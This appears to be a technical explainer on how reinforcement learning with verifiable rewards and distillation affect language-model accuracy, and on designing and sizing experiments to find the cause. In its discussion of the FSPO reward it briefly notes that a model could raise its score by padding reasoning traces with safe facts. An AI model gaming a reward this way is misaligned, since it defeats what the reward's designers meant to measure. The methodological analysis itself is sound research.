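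The left-out questions can't show that the reward was responsible, though, because the models weren't trained on them at all. The evidence for that comes from the responses with wrong answers, which were from the same runs but which GRPO made less likely instead of more likely. The models then rejected the false statements in those responses more often, so the direction of the effect depends on the reward.

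#### Retracted statements and hard questions

Models remembered false statements about as well whether or not they retracted them later in the trace. On TriviaQA, the average score was 3.8 for retracted statements and 3.9 for the others. GRPO reinforces the words "Everest is in Arizona" as strongly as the correction that follows. In a hand-checked sample, about one in ten labels for whether a model had retracted a statement were wrong, and such errors could hide a small difference.

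The scores were highest for hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages. With eight rollouts, a single correct response gets an advantage of +2.65, while seven correct responses get +0.38 each. Hard questions also concern less familiar subjects, where a model may be easier to mislead, so larger advantages may not fully explain the scores.

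Using PPO instead of GRPO made little difference, and adding a KL penalty of 0.001 lowered the QuALITY average only from 5.7 to 5.1. The models also kept most of the false statements through a second pass over the data.

#### How much this explains

The effect is small compared with how often the models picked their own false statement before any reward, which was 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA. Picking a false statement from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal tried to address this by tracking the probability of the statement itself given the original question, which rose sharply only for rewarded statements.

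In most of the multiple-choice questions, the true answer wasn't among the options, so a model could learn a falsehood without forgetting the truth. A hand-checked sample from TriviaQA contained 39 questions that did include the true answer. After one pass through the training data, the models' picks of the true answer fell from 27 to 15, while picks of the rewarded falsehood rose from 8 to 14 and picks of the other wrong options rose from 4 to 10. Only about half of the lost right answers went to the rewarded falsehood, so learning that falsehood can't explain the whole loss, though the sample is very small.

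The main limit on applying these results to a typical regression is that these models were trained on factual questions. A solution to an algebra problem contains few claims about the world, so RLVR on mathematics alone gives this mechanism few claims to affect. The mechanism could matter more in mixed training such as R1's, which also covered science.

### A reward for each reasoning step

If rewarding only the final answer reinforces false statements, rewarding true statements in the reasoning steps should help. Li and Ng proposed such a reward after comparing released models. They based it on their argument that training becomes unstable when the correct answers that earn rewards are rare.

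However, the variance of the update is high on very hard questions only relative to the average update. In the paper's simplified version of RLVR, the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, so it is largest when $p$ is 50% and shrinks towards zero on very hard questions.

Their method, called FSPO, splits the trace into sentences and has a checking model compare each one with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward for a response with $N$ sentences $z_1,\dots,z_N$ is

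$$R=R_{\mathrm{answer}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_{\mathrm{fact}}(z_j)$$

FSPO also changes the advantage of individual sentences. In a response with an advantage of +1.7, a contradicted sentence gets −1.7 and the rest keep +1.7. In a response with a negative advantage, a supported sentence gets a positive advantage. This directly addresses false steps in correct answers.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B's truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The baseline was a model with no further training, so these gains include the effect of everything in the run. The starting score on HaluEval-QA was slightly below chance, and some of that gain may come from the trained model giving more answers that the scorer could read.

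The relevant control is GRPO on the same questions with a reward for answers only. Li and Ng report that FSPO outperformed this control on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, and that FSPO's traces were more factual at a similar length. The content of the reward therefore seems to matter for factual accuracy. But this comparison doesn't show that the answer-only reward made the model worse than it was before training.

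The formula could also reward the wrong thing. A wrong answer reached through fully supported sentences earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer whose sentences the passages neither support nor contradict. A model could raise its score by padding the trace with safe facts. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalising every false statement may discourage a model from trying out an idea and rejecting it, a habit that helps in mathematics.

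### Reinforcement learning that improves recall

Atmakuru and Goyal's models learned some false statements but also became more accurate. After two passes through the training data, average accuracy on 1,000 questions left out of training rose from 45.8% to 54.7% on QuALITY and from 61.8% to 65.0% on TriviaQA. All six models improved on both tests. The TriviaQA gains ranged from 0.9 points for Qwen3-4B, which could easily be chance, to 5.7 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 3 unpaired standard errors.

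Training couldn't have taught the models the answers to questions they never saw, unless two questions happened to share a fact. It more likely made them better at retrieving what they had already stored, but the scoring allows other explanations. On QuALITY, the reward gave partial credit for the required format, so some of the gain may come from better formatting. On TriviaQA, a response counted as correct if a right answer appeared anywhere in its final answer, so the models could also have scored higher by naming several candidates.

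R1-Zero trained partly on science questions and improved on SimpleQA, while DeepMath-Zero trained on mathematics and lost accuracy on TriviaQA. This suggests that recall improves when the reward covers factual questions and may get worse when it doesn't. But the models also differ in size, family and starting checkpoint. A direct test would train one base model twice with the same reward rule and number of steps, once on mathematics alone and once with some of the problems replaced by factual questions.

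## Planning and sizing a study that can settle the cause

DeepSeek's scores cover V3-Base with SFT, RLVR, both and neither. This is a factorial design, in which each treatment is tested with and without the other. If the drop remains after rescoring, someone with one 7B model can run the same design with better controls.

| Arm | Training | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | The score before any training |
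| SFT | SFT on a teacher's reasoning traces | The effect of distillation |
| RLVR | RLVR from the starting checkpoint | The effect of RLVR on its own |
| SFT, then RLVR | RLVR from the SFT checkpoint | Whether RLVR's effect depends on SFT |
| Random reward | The same reinforcement learning from the starting checkpoint, with random rewards | Whether the reward did the damage |
| Own-trace SFT | SFT on the starting model's own correct traces | Whether the teacher's text did the damage |

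The starting checkpoint must score high enough on the ability being studied for a drop to be measurable. For instruction-following, a chat model that scores about 70% on IFEval is a better choice than a base model that scores near the floor.

All arms should train on the same questions, limited to those that both the teacher and the starting model can solve at least sometimes. Otherwise the own-trace arm would get an easier set. The two SFT arms also need the same number of responses per question. If the study is meant to compare training objectives, that number should match the number of rollouts per question in RLVR.

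Every model then takes the same tests with thinking on and off, and the scorer removes the reasoning trace before marking the answer. For models that always wrote a trace in training, a modest token budget for thinking can replace the "off" setting.

It's best to choose the main score and the final training step in advance. Picking the best checkpoint afterwards favors those that scored well by luck, especially on a small test. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning with one or a few GPUs, describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 TriviaQA questions but 55.6% on a test with 500 questions per dataset.

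### Reading the grid

The scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented IFEval scores, % | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 71 |
| SFT | 58 | 68 |
| RLVR | 64 | 65 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 57 | 64 |
| Random reward | 69 | 70 |
| Own-trace SFT | 67 | 69 |

Let $Y_{00}$, $Y_{10}$, $Y_{01}$ and $Y_{11}$ be the scores of the first four arms, in that order. The main effect of a treatment is its average effect with and without the other treatment:

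$$M_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \tfrac12\big[(Y_{10}-Y_{00})+(Y_{11}-Y_{01})\big], \qquad M_{\mathrm{RL}} = \tfrac12\big[(Y_{01}-Y_{00})+(Y_{11}-Y_{10})\big]$$

In the same notation, the interaction is

$$I = (Y_{11}-Y_{10})-(Y_{01}-Y_{00})$$

With thinking on, SFT lowers the score by 12 points without RLVR and 7 with it, so its main effect is −9.5. RLVR lowers the score by 6 points on its own and 1 after SFT, so its main effect is −3.5 and the interaction is +5. With thinking off, the main effects are −2 for SFT and −5 for RLVR. In this example, most of the drop from SFT appears only when the model writes a trace, while RLVR alone lowers the score by 6 points with thinking on or off.

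The other two arms narrow down the causes. Training with random rewards lowers the score by only 1 point with thinking on, so the content of the reward accounts for about 5 of the 6 points lost with RLVR. SFT on the model's own traces lowers the score by 3 points and SFT on the teacher's traces lowers it by 12, so the teacher's text accounts for 9 of those 12 points.

RLVR's main effect of −3.5 points is the average of a 6-point loss in one model and a 1-point loss in the other. An average can mislead when the interaction is this large, so the report should give the effect for each model.

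### How many questions

Before training anything, a planner can calculate the smallest drop that the test is likely to detect. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the 5% significance level. To meet that standard, the drop must be at least about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power).

IFEval has 541 prompts. Near 70% accuracy, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of

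$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.7\times0.3}{541}} \approx 0.078$$

or about 8 points. Detecting 3 points the same way would take about 3,700 prompts. SimpleQA is large enough to detect just under 3 points at 30% accuracy.

Pairing the models' results by question and sampling several answers both help. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions $n$ needed to detect a difference $\delta$:

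$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}$$

The $z$ terms add up to 2.8 here. $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers sampled per question from models A and B, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of repeated answers to the same question. $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the models' true accuracies varies from question to question. It is small when the same questions are hard for both models. Sampling more answers per question reduces the $\sigma^2$ terms but not $\omega^2$.

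At 70% accuracy, one answer has a variance of 0.21. Suppose that 0.12 of this comes from differences in difficulty and 0.09 from random sampling, and that the two models' accuracies on each prompt have a correlation of 0.8. Then $\omega^2$ is 0.048, and 541 prompts can detect the following differences:

| Comparison | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 7.8 points | 6.1 points |
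| Paired | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |

These figures depend on the assumed split, so a planner should estimate it from a pilot with repeated answers. IFEval responses seem to vary a lot. *VerIF* (2025) tested two fine-tuned models and found that the share of prompts solved in at least one of 64 attempts was over 20% higher than the single-attempt score.

Miller's example understates the benefit of pairing. With two equal variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, $\omega^2$ should be 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference therefore takes about 730 questions, not 969. The error doesn't affect the general formula.

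Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked how much these methods help on real tests. With one answer per question, the variance of a paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, which is half the unpaired variance for two models with similar scores. For models scoring about 70% on IFEval, the smallest detectable difference is then about 5.5 points, close to the 5.7 in the table. Wang also found that random variation in answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does, so repeated sampling is often worthwhile.

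Saved checkpoints can supply some of the repeated answers. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 problems. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging this way works only if the model's ability barely changes between those checkpoints.

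Pairing results by problem can make an unclear difference convincing. In a test of deliberate forgetting, Zhou and colleagues reduced a model's score from 45 to 37 out of 150 problems, a drop of only about one unpaired standard error. But the model lost eight right answers and gained none. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of all eight changes going the same way, in either direction, would be $2\times0.5^8$, or 0.8%.

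Lowering the temperature is a poor shortcut to a precise result. It removes some of the random variation in answers to each question but can make scores differ more between questions. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the lowest variance that repeated sampling could reach. Treating related questions as independent is another poor shortcut, because it makes the standard error too small. If a factual test asks four questions about each fact, the standard error calculation should group them by fact. Grouping related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that Miller analysed.

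### How many training runs

Testing a trained model on more questions measures that model more precisely, but it can't show what the same recipe would have produced with another random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one SFT recipe three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. If they had done only the second run, a comparison with a different recipe could have shown a regression of nearly 8 points that was due to the seed.

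Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation between training runs, $S$ the number of runs per arm, and $K$ the number of answers per question from each run. The variance of the difference between two trained arms is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{2\tau^2}{S}+\frac{\omega^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{nKS}$$

Only more runs reduce the first term. If $\tau$ is 2 points and each arm has one run, the smallest detectable difference is 7.9 points even with unlimited questions. A study with one run per arm also can't estimate $\tau$, so it can show that one checkpoint is worse than another but not that one method is worse.

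A study still needs enough questions, even if it runs many seeds. Runs with different seeds all use the same questions, so, as Wang points out, the spread between seeds doesn't show how much the scores would change with different questions.

Published values of this spread differ a lot. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7B vision-language model with GRPO from two starting points, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.2 points for one starting point and 1.1 for the other, but it reached 3.4 on one individual test. *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 points for its main method on an 8B model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on coding problems, found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and at most 0.5 at 32B. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got 4.4 points, and Verma assumes about 5 based on his own runs.

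Most of these estimates come from only three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos, that range is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

If the test itself added no error, each arm would need about $2(2.8\,\tau/\delta)^2$ runs:

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 |
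| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 98 |

The formula assumes that $\tau$ is known, so in practice the smallest entries should be at least three. The standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size.

Six runs per arm is a reasonable compromise for a 7B model if a pilot suggests that $\tau$ is no more than about 2 points. Under the IFEval assumptions above, a study of this size with two answers per prompt from each run would detect a difference of about 3.4 points if $\tau$ is 1, or 4.4 points if it is 2. Each run of the two-stage arm should start from a different SFT run, so that the results also reflect variation between SFT runs.

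### What it costs and what to cut

Song and colleagues report that 200 steps of reinforcement learning took about 150 A100 GPU-hours for a 7B or 8B model. Three arms of the grid use reinforcement learning, so six seeds require 18 runs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours. That is about two weeks on one machine with eight A100s. This estimate assumes a similar setup, with one response per problem. GRPO with 16 rollouts for each of the same problems would take many more GPU-hours.

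SFT can take much less compute. Training s1-32B took only about 7 GPU-hours, though on newer hardware. Testing adds about 78,000 IFEval responses if, in each mode, each of the 30 trained models answers every prompt twice and the starting model answers it 12 times.

| Cut | GPU-hours saved | What the study can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Random-reward arm | 900 | Whether the reward caused the damage or any similar updates would have |
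| RLVR-only arm | 900 | The effect of RLVR without SFT, and the interaction |
| Three of the six runs per arm | 1,350 | Smaller effects (with $\tau$ at 2 points, the limit rises from 4.4 to about 5.7) |
| A 1.5B model instead of 7B | 1,440 | Whether the result holds at 7B |
| All but one run per arm | 2,250 | Anything about a method, as opposed to particular checkpoints |

The random-reward arm is the first to cut or postpone, because it matters only if RLVR lowers the score. A developer who always uses a cold start can drop the RLVR-only arm next and start any random-reward runs from the SFT checkpoint. Someone asking whether RLVR is harmful in itself needs to keep the RLVR-only arm. Cutting own-trace SFT or the tests with thinking off saves almost nothing.

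Three runs per arm should be the minimum. If the budget can't cover that for every arm, comparing two arms with enough repeats to answer one question is better than running every arm once.

### Which result permits which claim

In this table, "drop" means a decrease whose confidence interval, including variation between runs, excludes zero. Each claim applies only to the model, data and number of steps in the study.

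| Result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| RLVR lowers the score from both starting points, and random rewards lower it clearly less | The reward contributes to the drop, with or without SFT |
| RLVR lowers the score from the start but not after SFT, and the interaction is clear | RLVR's effect depends on SFT, unless SFT had already pushed the score to its floor |
| RLVR and random rewards cause equal drops | The results give no reason to blame the content of the reward |
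| Teacher-trace SFT lowers the score clearly more than own-trace SFT | The teacher's responses cause part of the drop |
| Both kinds of SFT cause equal drops | The cause is something they share, such as the questions or the training settings |
| The drop is clearly larger with thinking on than off | Writing a trace causes part of the drop |
| No clear drop, and the interval excludes losses above 3 points | Any loss is probably smaller than 3 points |
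| No clear drop, but the interval is wide | The study is inconclusive |

Calling two arms equal also requires a narrow confidence interval around their difference, because noisy arms can look equal by chance. A significant drop in one arm and a nonsignificant drop in another don't establish that the drops differ, so the study has to test the difference between them.

A clear result for SFT applies only to the kind of SFT tested, because the choice of SFT method can change how well a model scores after the same reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ordinary SFT with a version that weights the training examples differently. After the same GRPO training, a 0.6B model scored 37.3% on IFEval with ordinary SFT and 57.7% with the weighted version.

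### What to publish

According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning rarely explain how they standardised their evaluations. A study that tries to identify a cause should publish enough for others to repeat the analysis without retraining:

- the starting checkpoint, the checkpoint after every stage, and several from within each stage
- the training questions, teacher traces and reward code
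- a sample of rollouts with the score for each part of the reward
- every raw test output, with its question, training seed and sampling seed
- parse rates, truncation rates and trace lengths for each arm and mode
- the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers
- prompts, chat templates, decoding settings, token limits and software versions
- paired differences with their standard errors, and the score of every run, including failed ones
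- the decision rules, with the date on which the researchers fixed them.

Software versions matter because the effect of an update can look like variation between seeds. Verma found that one result failed to reproduce because a software library had changed.

### From a 7B model to a commercial one

A finding at 7B may not hold at other sizes. For example, unanswerable problems restored refusals in Song and colleagues' larger models but hardly affected the 1.5B one. Running the grid at both sizes would add 1,260 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning and show whether the effect differs. Two sizes would still be too few to extrapolate to a model a hundred times larger.

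Model families also respond differently to the same training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave four models of 21 to 36 billion parameters the same kind of SFT, then asked them to reason in English about Greek questions. The model based on gpt-oss-20b complied 62.5% of the time, the Qwen model 44.8%, and the two Nemotron models never did. Each model had only one run, and in their three-seed test, changing only the seed moved the overall score by 7.7 points and the logic score by 21. The gap between the gpt-oss and Qwen models could therefore be chance, but the gap between those two and the Nemotron models is probably too large to be.

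R1-Zero also trained for about fifty times as many steps as the runs in the cost estimate (10,400 compared with 200). A short run that shows no decline therefore can't rule out slow damage, or damage that begins after a change in the data or reward.

Outsiders usually don't know how many training stages a commercial model went through, their order or the rewards used. An experiment on a 7B model can show that a particular reward can remove abstentions, and an outsider can check whether a commercial model also abstains less than its predecessor. But a different reward, new SFT data or preference training could produce the same pattern, so a match makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

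The developer could narrow down the possible causes without revealing its training data by publishing the shares of questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer before and after each training stage, with the same prompts and scoring throughout. To establish the cause, it would have to repeat the suspected stage more than once, changing only the suspected ingredient.
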